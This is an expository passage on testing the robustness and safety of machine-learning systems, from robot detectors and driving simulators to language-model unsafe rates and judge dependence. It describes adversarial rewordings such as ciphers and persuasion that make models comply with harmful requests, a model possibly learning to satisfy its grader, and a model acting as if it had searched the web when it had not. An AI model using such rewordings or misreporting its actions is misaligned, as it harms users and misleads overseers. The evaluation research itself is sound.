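Mutation testing has also been applied to robots, although mainly to their detectors. *UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) creates mutants of eight detection networks for three industrial robots. One robot removes stickers from laptops, another takes laptops apart, and the third interacts with people and must detect faces. Each time a mutant processes an image, it switches off randomly chosen neurons or blocks of neighbouring ones. Its outputs therefore vary from run to run, which imitates an uncertain network.

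For the face detectors, the standard mutation score was 1 for all three test sets, so it could not rank them. Lu and colleagues therefore also counted individual objects. An object matches if the original and the mutant give it the same label and their boxes overlap sufficiently; otherwise the mutant has missed it:

miss score = missed objects / (missed objects + matched objects)

For one of the face detectors, the miss score was 0.50 on images with one to three faces, 0.32 with four to nine and 0.19 with ten or more. Lu and colleagues take a higher score to mean a better test set, but they did not check whether higher-scoring sets reveal more real faults.

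The ranking also depended on the detector. For four of the five sticker detectors, one set of computer-generated images had a higher miss score than real photographs. For the fifth, the photographs scored higher, at 0.274 compared with 0.049 for the generated images. An engineer who replaced one sticker detector with another therefore could not assume that the best test set for the old detector was also the best for the new one.

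The setting was industrial, but the tests were offline, and no robot removed a sticker or a screw. The effect on the robot depends on the kind of error. Isaku and colleagues searched for small image changes that would make three screw detectors fail. Two of the detectors mostly confused one class of object with another, while the third mostly put its boxes in the wrong place. A single mutation score covers both kinds of error, even though a misplaced box could send the screwdriver to the wrong spot and a missed screw would probably leave a part attached.

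### From the simulator to the road

Closed-loop results usually come from simulators, which differ from the road in their images, their physics and the behaviour of other road users. Ul Haq and colleagues measured the difference in images. They matched 92 simulated scenes with stretches of real driving that had similar steering angles, then compared each network's mean error on the two:

| Network | Mean error on real test images | Average difference between real and simulated | Scenes with a difference below 2.5° |
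|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.9° | 0.7° | 96% |
| Chauffeur | 1.4° | 2.0° | 66% |
| Komanda | 1.0° | 0.6° | 97% |

Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones. That may be true for finding large errors, but a limit of 2.5 degrees is lenient because the networks' errors on real images average about one degree. For Chauffeur, the difference was larger than the error. They also compared only predictions on images, so the result does not show whether a car that leaves its lane in the simulator would also leave it on a real road.

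False colours stopped 76 per cent of drives in the Udacity simulator but only 18 per cent in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the two simulators model the car's movement differently, and they warn that improvements in simulation may not carry over to real driving.

A simulator can get the failure rates wrong and still rank versions correctly. If it makes every version fail twice as often as it would on the road, the safer version still has the lower failure rate. Some evidence supports this limited use of simulation. Ul Haq and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which simulation revealed most of the faults that engineers had found by testing robots outdoors, as well as several that outdoor tests could not have revealed. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' results, the two simulators' failure rates differ greatly, but their rankings of disturbances partly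 agree, with a Spearman correlation of 0.57.

The argument fails if the simulator affects the versions differently. Whenever Chauffeur's errors on real and simulated images differed by more than the limit, they were larger on the simulated ones. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that Chauffeur had adapted too closely to the texture of real images, and that Autumn avoided this because it processes images before its network receives them. Suppose the shuttle company's old version fails 4 times per 1,000 kilometres on the road and 8 times in the simulator. The new version fails 3 times on the road but 10 times in the simulator, because it is more sensitive to artificial textures. Based on the simulator results, the company would reject the safer version.

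This is less likely when both versions share most of their training data and the new one started from the old weights. The company can check by driving several earlier versions along the same routes in the simulator and on a closed track, then counting how many pairs of versions rank in the same order in both. It should include versions that process images differently, because the simulator is most likely to rank those incorrectly.

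## From robustness to a failure rate in use

Closed-loop tests can show which of two versions drives more safely in the situations they cover, but not how often the shuttles will fail in service. The failure rate also depends on the operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input in use. An update that makes the network better in snow but slightly worse in sunshine could cause more failures in a city where it hardly ever snows.

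Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, combined failures and frequencies in one measure, the probability of misclassification per input. They divide all possible inputs into cells and calculate:

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ, summed over all cells i

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The formula resembles the general formula for risk, except that it covers only the network and counts every error as equally harmful.

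### Three cells and two versions

Here is an invented example with three large cells:

| | Share of images | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability in clear daylight | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Failure probability in rain | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Failure probability in snow | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Unweighted mean | | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| Failure rate λ | | 0.0038 | 0.00455 |
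| Expected harm, if failures in snow do ten times the harm | | 0.0218 | 0.0091 |

Version 2 has the better unweighted mean because it improves so much in snow, but version 1 has the lower failure rate because 90 per cent of the images show clear daylight, where version 2 fails four times as often as version 1. Version 2 becomes the safer one if a failure in snow does more than 1.5 times as much harm as one elsewhere, perhaps because the shuttle takes longer to brake.

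Some robustness scores are unweighted means. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) defines aggregate robustness as the average accuracy over a set of tests, each with a different combination of image disturbances. Three disturbances with six strengths each, including zero, give 216 combinations. Only one leaves the images unaltered, so an average over all 216 gives ordinary images less than 0.5 per cent of the weight. The 125 combinations that use all three disturbances get 58 per cent.

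Equal weights are defensible when nobody knows the operational profile, because they ensure that rare conditions still affect the average. But a company that knows roughly how often blur, glare and darkness occur together could weight the tests accordingly. TestifAI cut the number of network runs by 60 to 80 per cent by running only the tests with one or two disturbances and predicting the results of the rest. The error in the aggregate score stayed below 7 per cent, which is still too much for comparing two similar versions.

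### Estimating the failure rate cell by cell

Zhao and colleagues use much smaller cells, so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They rely on an earlier finding that images with different correct labels are at least a distance 2r apart, where r is usually three to seven times the size of the disturbances in robustness research. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate r from the data and divide the input space into cells smaller than r.
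2. Estimate how often each cell occurs in use by fitting a smooth probability distribution to recorded inputs.
3. Determine each cell's correct label, draw random inputs from the cell and count how many the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell, add up the results and calculate an upper confidence bound from the combined uncertainty.

The method assumes that the recorded inputs represent actual use, although developers often collect equal numbers of images from each class. It also assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely and that the errors in the estimates are independent. Many cells contain no recorded input, so nobody knows their correct label. In those cells, the method treats the network's most common answer as correct. If a cell contains inputs with different labels, the method cautiously assumes that the network always fails there.

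Zhao and colleagues tried the method on three artificial data sets, each consisting of points on a square, and on two common image collections:

| Data | Error on test set | Average over cells, unweighted | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, first set | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Points, sparse set | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Points, dense set | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0235 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
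| Small colour photographs | 0.0853 | 0.238 | 0.234 |

Weighting raised the estimate on the first set because the most common points lie close to the decision boundary, where the network makes most of its mistakes. It lowered the estimate on the digits by about two thirds.

The low cell averages for the points, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as a sign that those networks are robust, may instead mean that the cell method underestimates λ. If the test points come from the same distribution as the points in use, the error on the test set is already an unbiased estimate of λ. For the sparse set, that error is almost ten times the weighted average. The rule for empty cells may be partly responsible. If the network gets every input in such a cell wrong in the same way, its wrong answer counts as the correct label and the cell's failure probability comes out as zero.

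The confidence bounds do not cover mistakes of this kind. For the first set, the upper bound is 0.004899, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. The published variance of 0.000004 would instead give a bound of about 0.0088, so 0.000004 is probably the standard deviation.

### Too many cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A square has two dimensions, so 250 divisions along each side make 62,500 cells. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 dimensions, so even cutting each dimension in half would produce 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells.

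For the image collections, Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, and divided the space of those numbers into cells. They tested only the most common cells, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. At 0.43 and 6.74 seconds per cell, this comes to about 20 and 43 hours of computing. They suggest that engineers could assume the network always fails in the untested cells. But if those cells make up 1 per cent of use, this assumption adds 0.01 to the failure rate, which is more than the whole rate of either version in the three-cell example.

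Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method. (They are not the Dong and colleagues who studied neuron coverage.) Instead of testing the most common cells, they draw a random sample of k recorded images, measure the failure probability λᵢ in a small region around each one, and weight it by how common such images are:

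estimated λ = Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the k sampled regions

This makes the work manageable, but conditions missing from the recordings are also missing from the estimate.

Dong and colleagues used the method to compare ordinary training with training on adversarial examples. On the colour photographs, adversarial training raised the test-set error from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent but reduced the estimated failure rate. In a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, it lowered average precision, a measure of how well the robot detects the signs, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the robot less reliable even though its network is more robust.

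They summarise the trade-off as reliability = generalisability × robustness, where generalisability means performance on new inputs. Taken literally, with average precision as the measure of generalisability, this equation would require the robot's robustness to rise by 21 per cent to make up for the loss. If robustness had started above 0.83 out of 1, no improvement could have been enough.

### Counting rare failures

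The company can also estimate the failure rate by running the system in a random sample of actual use and counting the failures. If the system fails in each trial with probability λ, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − λ)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound after a test without failures:

λ ≤ 3 / n, approximately

After 3,000 trips without a failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about one in 1,000. If one trip fails, the company needs about 4,740 trips in total to make the same claim. It should count trips, or encounters with pedestrians, instead of images, because successive images are not independent.

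Testing takes impractically long when the required failure rate is very low. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument. If aircraft software may fail only once in a billion hours, even a billion hours of testing would take one computer more than 100,000 years. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes a similar calculation for driverless cars. Road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so showing that a driverless car is at least as safe would take about 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

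Comparing two versions takes more failures than people might expect. Suppose the company drives both versions the same distance. If their failure rates are equal, about half of all failures will come from the new version. If the new version's rate is half as high, about a third will. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company needs N failures in all:

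N = (1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(1/3 × 2/3))² / (1/2 − 1/3)² ≈ 70

If the old version has one collision per million kilometres, each version would have to drive about 45 million kilometres. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more data. For the two versions in the three-cell example, the company would need about 970 failures, or 116,000 independent images for each version. Testing both versions on the same images and applying McNemar's test would require fewer images if the versions share many errors.

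The company can save more work by testing extra images from the cells where failures are common, then weighting the results to match the operational profile. For version 1, the best division of 10,000 images is about 6,870 in daylight, 2,160 in rain and 970 in snow. This estimate is about as precise as one from 22,000 randomly drawn images. To choose the division, the company needs a rough estimate of each cell's failure rate, which it could take from the previous version.

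### Carrying evidence over from an earlier version

Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free trips starts again with every update, because each update produces a different network. A company that updates its network every month might never collect enough evidence about any version. Bayesian methods can use earlier knowledge by starting from a prior belief about the failure rate and revising it as test results come in.

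The prior belief can easily be too optimistic. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore developed a conservative approach in 2011, which asks for only a limited statement of belief and assumes the least favourable distribution that fits it. Suppose the company is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most some higher value p. After n trips without a failure, its confidence that λ ≤ p is at least:

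θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

If the company starts out 90 per cent confident that the rate is at most 0.0001, it needs about 830 failure-free trips to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most 0.001. It would need about 3,000 without a prior belief. If it starts out only 50 per cent confident, it needs about 3,270, so the weaker prior belief does not reduce the number of trips. A single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the least favourable distribution then gives the good versions a failure rate of zero, which the failure rules out. To continue after a failure, the company would have to justify a lower bound above zero on the rate.

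The prior confidence needs a source. Zhao and colleagues note that models like Kalra and Paddock's usually leave out what engineers know about the network. A Bayesian follow-up by some of the same researchers could include this knowledge but did not show where to get it, and Zhao and colleagues present the cell method as a possible source. A robustness score could also supply prior confidence, but only if earlier version pairs have shown how much confidence it justifies.

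The company might want to reuse its belief about the old version as its prior belief about the new one, because it is sure the new version is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can be too optimistic even if the new version is indeed no worse. For example, suppose the old version's failure rate is either 0.01 or 0.0001, with equal probability. If the company applies the same belief to the new version and then sees 300 trips without a failure, the expected failure rate is 0.00058. But if the update improves a bad network from 0.01 to 0.003 and leaves a good one unchanged, the same 300 trips give an expected rate of 0.00096. The expected rate is higher, even though the update never makes the network worse, because a network with a failure rate of 0.003 is much more likely to complete 300 trips without a failure than one with a rate of 0.01.

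### What changes after release

A failure rate applies only while the operational profile stays the same. In the three-cell example, version 1 has the lower failure rate when snow makes up 1 per cent of the images, but version 2 does if snow rises above about 1.5 per cent, replacing clear daylight. A hard winter or a new route into the hills could easily cause such a change. The failure rates within the cells can also change, for instance as camera lenses get scratched.

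Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile continuously from live data and using statistical methods to detect sudden changes. This is fairly easy because it doesn't require correct labels. Changes in the failure rate are harder to detect. If the company expects two failures a month and the true rate doubles, it will see about four a month. But four or more failures occur by chance in about 14 per cent of months when the rate hasn't changed, so the company may take several months to notice the increase.

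Attackers make the operational profile less useful because they choose inputs instead of meeting them at random. Suppose the third cell contained road signs with stickers instead of snow. Vandals could then make these signs more common. If they controlled one image in 200 and always chose it from this cell, version 2 would have the slightly lower failure rate. The cell's failure rate is also an average over random stickers, whereas vandals might find the most damaging one. Against attackers, the company therefore also needs worst-case measures, such as the smallest successful attack.

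People also adapt to the system. Pedestrians may step out in front of the shuttles more often once they learn that the shuttles always stop. If these encounters double and the new version halves the chance of missing a pedestrian, the number of missed pedestrians stays the same. Remote assistants who rarely see a mistake may check less carefully. The company may send the shuttles onto busier streets because they have done well on quiet ones.

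### Where a robustness score enters a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment, together with the evidence for each claim. Some countries require one in certain industries, as the United Kingdom does for nuclear energy. Dong and colleagues describe how an estimate of a network's failure rate fits into such an argument:

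1. Engineers identify hazards by asking what would happen if each piece of information in the system were wrong, late or missing.
2. They trace the events that lead from each cause to an accident. In their simulated underwater robot, a misclassified object could make the robot come too close to a pipeline.
3. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures cause the accident.
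4. They decide what probability of an accident is tolerable and work backwards to a limit for the network.
5. They estimate the network's failure rate and retrain the network if the rate is above the limit.

There is no general rule for how much risk is tolerable. Dong and colleagues list several existing principles, including British law's requirement that risks be as low as reasonably practicable and French railway law's requirement that a new system be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. They consider average human performance a promising benchmark for many AI systems, but there is little data on how often human divers make mistakes in underwater inspection.

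For the shuttles, suppose that at most one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million kilometres is tolerable. A pedestrian steps into a shuttle's path once every 100 kilometres, and a separate radar fails to trigger the brakes in one of 1,000 such encounters. If the network and the radar fail independently, the network may miss one pedestrian in 100:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 / 10,000,000

This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose that 2 per cent of encounters happen in thick fog and that the network and the radar fail only then. With the same average failure rates, the network would miss half the pedestrians in fog and the radar would miss 5 per cent. Even if their failures in fog were independent, there would be one collision per 200,000 kilometres, 50 times the tolerable rate. The company therefore needs failure rates for each condition as well as an average.

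A robustness score belongs at the lowest level of this argument, as evidence about the network's failure rate, but only some scores are direct evidence. Accuracy on disturbed images estimates 1 − λᵢ if the disturbances represent those in use. The company's score of 0.84 does not estimate 1 − λᵢ, because it counts unchanged answers instead of correct ones. The company could still cite the score as a reason for some prior confidence in the new version if it has validated the score on earlier version pairs.

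### Standards and rules

Current standards describe how to produce evidence of robustness but leave the required level to the user. ISO/IEC 24029-1, an overview published in 2021, sets out six steps: state the robustness goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the outcomes, interpret them, and decide whether the network meets the goals. It states that statistical tests should use data that cover the input conditions of the intended application and a threshold set in advance. It also states that test inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee performance.

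ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It builds on the existing vehicle safety standards and requires an assurance argument, safety requirements for the AI components and continued checks after release. It is therefore closer to Dong and colleagues' approach than to setting a minimum robustness score.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not set a pass mark either. The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the text, which requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a high-risk system's life. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the system's accuracy and how they measured it, but the article does not require them to declare robustness scores. It does address some of the changes that can follow a release, by requiring providers to guard against adversarial examples and, if a system continues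 to learn, against biased outputs that influence its later inputs.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are:

| High-risk systems | Date |
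|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Companies that follow a harmonised standard, an officially recognised European technical standard, are presumed to comply with the matching requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared. That standard covers quality management, so providers still have no harmonised standard for measuring robustness.

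Road vehicles come under separate EU legislation, so most of the AI Act does not apply to the shuttles directly. Lawmakers intend to add corresponding requirements to the vehicle rules. The 2026 amendment gave machinery, including industrial robots, the same treatment.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly, so companies will have to judge whether retraining a network counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

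US rules for medical devices deal with planned updates more directly. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In its guidance, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, how it will test each one and how they could affect benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

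Such a plan sets the acceptance criteria before anyone sees the results of an update, but the criteria have to reflect harm. If a plan required only that overall accuracy not fall, a manufacturer could replace version 2 in the three-cell example with version 1. The failure rate would drop from 0.00455 to 0.0038, but if failures in the rarest cell do ten times the harm of other failures, the expected harm would more than double.

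## Scores for language models and their updates

Every failure rate so far has required a known correct answer for each input. But a language model writes text, and most questions have many good answers. If the shuttle company added a chatbot for passengers, a tester could not check its directions to the airport against a single label.

To measure safety, testers usually send the model a list of harmful requests and use a judge, often another language model, to decide whether each response gives real help. They seldom alter the model's weights. Mutation here usually means rewording the prompt, the text the model receives, and checking whether the response stays safe. The main score is the unsafe rate:

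unsafe rate = Σ h(xᵢ, yᵢₖ) / (n × K), summed over n requests and K responses to each

Here h is 1 if the judge classifies response yᵢₖ as helping with harmful request xᵢ, and 0 otherwise. A chatbot that refuses every request has an unsafe rate of zero, just as a network that labels every image "empty road" gives the same label however the image is changed.

### A reasoning-tuned model and its restoration

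A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a trace, before its final answer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with VibeThinker-3B, a version that other developers had trained further to reason better. Latif's team then trained VibeThinker again to restore its safety.

At each step of the restoration, the researchers made 30 copies of the model by adding random noise to its weights, scored the copies' responses, and moved the model's weights towards those of the better copies. The copies resemble post-training mutants, but they are used for training instead of testing. Another term pulled the weights back towards their starting values. The training used only 30 requests, half of them harmful, and a safety instruction that the researchers removed for the final test.

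That test used 200 harmful requests from two benchmarks, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, with eight responses to each:

| Model | Unsafe final answers | Unsafe responses, including the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| VibeThinker-3B, restored | 10.4% | 9.9% |

The restoration lowered the rate for whole responses by 5.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 7.6). The model solved 185 of 200 mathematics problems, down from 186. The earlier rise of 4.9 points, from Qwen2.5-3B to VibeThinker, has no published interval.

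The same judge model graded both the training and the test, by nearly the same criteria, so the restored model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. Latif and colleagues trained only one copy per method, and they had checked earlier experiments on the same 200 requests. They did not measure whether the restored model refuses harmless requests more often, and their check on those requests counted a refusal as safe.

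They also tested whether reasoning makes models less safe. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Turning it on raised the rate of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.2 percentage points across the four sizes tested, though the smallest increase was not quite significant (p = 0.054). A company can therefore make a model less safe without retraining it, so changes to settings need testing too.

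In another model family, OLMo 3, the final reasoning version gave more unsafe answers than the final ordinary version, but the two had different training data. The ordinary version's unsafe rate on AILuminate rose from 4.8 to 9.8 per cent between its first and last stages of further training.

### Noise in the unsafe rate

Latif and colleagues first tested the restored models with a single response per request, always choosing the most probable next word. This should give the same text every time, but small rounding differences changed almost every response between runs. For a model trained with GRPO, a rival method, the unsafe rate was 3.0 points above VibeThinker's in one run and 5.5 points below in the next. With eight responses per request, the difference was close to zero.

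More responses reduce only part of the noise. If pᵢ is the probability of an unsafe response to request i, then:

variance of the unsafe rate = (variance of pᵢ + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K) / n

Suppose a chatbot responds unsafely half the time to one in five requests and never to the rest. With 200 requests, the standard error of the measured unsafe response rate is 2.1 percentage points with one response per request and 1.5 with eight. Reducing it below 1.4 points requires more requests.

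### What rewording did to the scores

SORRY-Bench includes 20 ways of rewording its requests: six writing styles, five forms of persuasion, four ciphers and five translations. Latif and colleagues applied all of them to 17 model configurations and later added the restored model. The benchmark's own judge measured how often each model fulfilled the request:

| Model | Original requests | Average of 20 styles | Highest style |
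|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2% | 38.0% | 94.3% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 38.5% | 29.0% | 58.8% |
| VibeThinker-3B, restored | 19.0% | 14.3% | 23.4% |

VibeThinker looks less safe than Qwen2.5-3B on the original requests but safer on the reworded ones, both on average and for the most effective style. The claim that tuning for reasoning made this model less safe therefore depends on how the requests are worded.

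A rate may be low after rewording because the model failed to decode a cipher or finish its answer, rather than because it refused. In a related test on AILuminate, VibeThinker gave no final answer to 435 of 1,200 requests. Its unsafe rate was 18.3 per cent among completed answers but 11.7 per cent across all requests. Qwen2.5-3B's rate was 15.5 per cent, so which version looks safer depends on whether VibeThinker's unfinished responses are counted.

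Latif and colleagues warn that the base rates, the results on the original requests, may not come from matched generation and judging settings. Neither the fall from 38.5 to 19.0 per cent after restoration nor the change under rewording can therefore be attributed to a single cause. These settings can change the scores a lot. The researchers raised one OLMo 3 model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, from 1.0 to 1.3. Its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 3.4 to 8.3 per cent according to one judge, but fell from 15.6 to 5.7 per cent according to the benchmark's own judge.

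The restored model's figures are also inconsistent, because its averages for the four groups of styles imply an overall average of 11.8 per cent, not 14.3. The highest of 20 noisy results is likely to be too high. If every style had a true rate of 19 per cent and the errors were independent, the highest of 20 results, each based on 440 requests, would average about 22.5 per cent by chance.

The company could avoid some of these problems by using the same settings and judge for both versions and reporting unfinished answers separately.

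### Dependence on the judge

In a separate comparison, Latif and colleagues had three language models judge responses from several versions of OLMo 3. These are the unsafe rates for three of the versions:

| Version | Claude Haiku as judge | GPT as judge | Claude Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Zero-General | 67% | 31% | 21% |
| Base | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| RL-Zero-Math | 46% | 41% | 20% |

Haiku and GPT rank the three versions in exactly opposite orders. The judges' rankings correlated at 0.95 or more over the full set of versions, but that is less reassuring when comparing a model with its successor.

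As with a simulator, a judge's mistakes do little harm if they affect both versions equally. Suppose the judge detects a share s of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. If the true unsafe rate is p, then:

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If s and f are the same for both versions, the measured difference between their rates is smaller than the true difference but has the same sign. But an update can change f by changing the model's style. Suppose both versions have a true rate of 5 per cent and the judge detects 90 per cent of unsafe responses. If the new version discusses dangers at more length and f rises from 2 to 7 per cent, the measured rate rises from 6.4 to 11.2 per cent. Haiku often disagreed with the other judges by flagging long discussions of harmful topics as unsafe.

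Human checks can change the result drastically. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 1,836 variants of 97 harmful prompts, made mostly by changing a few words or paraphrasing. A majority vote of three automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original prompt but complied with a variant. The researchers confirmed only 19. In 159 cases, the variant no longer had the original harmful intent, and in another 94, the response did not really comply.

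In a random sample of variants, 89 per cent kept the original intent, but only 28 per cent of the flagged variants clearly did. Because real failures were so rare, faulty variants could produce most of the apparent failures even if only a small share of variants were faulty. The true number of failures may exceed 19, because the researchers checked only flagged responses.

They also compared the tests with the safety claims in the two models' system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's behaviour. They identified 56 claims, of which prompts could test 29. The selected SORRY-Bench prompts covered 17 of those 29. A model can therefore score well on the benchmark while many of its developer's safety claims remain untested.

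### Code that works but is not secure

When a language model writes code, testers can run the code instead of relying on a judge. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) used a benchmark that separately tests whether a program works and whether it has a particular security weakness. They made 18 changes at every token (a word or piece of a word) in each prompt, and each change altered one character, three characters or one token.

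Some changes to the prompts affected the code's security without affecting its function. In one case, a single wrong letter in the task description made a model leave out a check on where the program extracted files. The program still worked, so a test of function alone would have missed the difference. Repeating unaltered prompts changed the outcome in only 2 of 324 cases, so random variation explains few of the changes in outcome.

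The two tests can also rank models differently. On the original Python tasks, DeepSeek-Coder wrote working programs more often than CodeLlama (82.7 against 76.0 per cent), but slightly fewer of its programs were both working and secure (38.7 against 40.0 per cent). A team that accepted an update because more of its code worked could therefore end up with less code that is also secure.

Most individual changes had no effect. Sternfeld and colleagues count a task as sensitive if at least ten changes altered the outcome. With prompts of 100 to 146 tokens, ten changes are only about 0.4 to 0.6 per cent of the total.

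### A proposed robustness metric

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proposes a score that needs no judge. It compares the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token before and after a small change to the prompt:

R_stab(x) = 1 − max Σ JS(Pₜ(x), Pₜ(x′)) / (T × ln 2)

Pₜ(x) is the set of probabilities at step t for prompt x. The sum runs over the T steps, and the maximum is over the altered prompts x′. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and ln 2 for probabilities with no overlap. A score of 1 means that none of the alterations changed the probabilities.

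In the thesis, Maloyan tested the score on one model, GPT-4o-mini, using 20 prompts and five harmless changes to each. The average score was 0.115, with a standard deviation of 0.139 between prompts. The share of changes that left the whole response identical was 0.05. Maloyan's only hypothesis was that the score would be at least as high as this share, and the thesis notes that confirming it would take a larger sample.

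This is very weak evidence of validity, because the comparison does not involve wrong answers, harmful responses or successful attacks. Each original and altered prompt was run only once, for a total of 120 model calls, so there is no estimate of how much the score varies when the prompt stays the same. The score can also fall when only the phrasing changes. "Yes, the shuttle stops there" and "The shuttle does stop there" mean the same thing, but a step-by-step comparison could treat them as very different.

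The thesis also proves an upper limit on vulnerability for systems with a fixed set of possible decisions, under certain assumptions about the attack. The limit is one minus the probability that small changes leave the decision intact. If that probability were 0.05, attacks could still succeed up to 95 per cent of the time.

### Safety or general capability?

A safety score may also rise because a model has become more capable in general. Latif and colleagues note, citing a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, that gains on safety benchmarks need not reflect broader improvements in safety. In their own tests with reasoning off, the smallest Qwen3 model gave unsafe answers to 47.1 per cent of requests and the largest to 18.3 per cent, so safety mostly rose with size. But turning on reasoning, which should make a model more capable, made it less safe at every size. Restoring VibeThinker reduced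 unsafe responses by about a third and barely changed its mathematical ability, so the unsafe rate does not simply measure capability.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that two different safety measures agreed closely. For the first, they had 15 models respond to 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and a judge looked for any behaviour it considered misaligned. The second was Petri, an auditing tool that tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. For the 11 models with results from both, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973.

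Sheahan and Carroll note that both measures may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as invented facts and ignored instructions. If so, both rankings track general quality more than the risk of serious misbehaviour, and their high correlation is weaker convergent evidence than it seems. A partial correlation could help show whether general capability explains the agreement. If each ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with general capability, controlling for capability would reduce the correlation between the rankings to about 0.32.

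### Forecasts checked against real use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecast rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release for ChatGPT models at OpenAI, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and cut each one off just before a response.
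2. Have the new model write that response.
3. Use another model as a grader to measure the rate of each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.
4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers finalized their forecasts for the GPT-5.4 release before they looked at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the release. They studied earlier releases retrospectively.

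They compared the simulation with tests made up of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Among the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods measured and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the older tests. Among all kinds that changed this much, the simulation was right 84 per cent of the time. However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

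The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecast that nothing would change could also correlate highly. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9.

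The largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and expect better engineering to reduce them.

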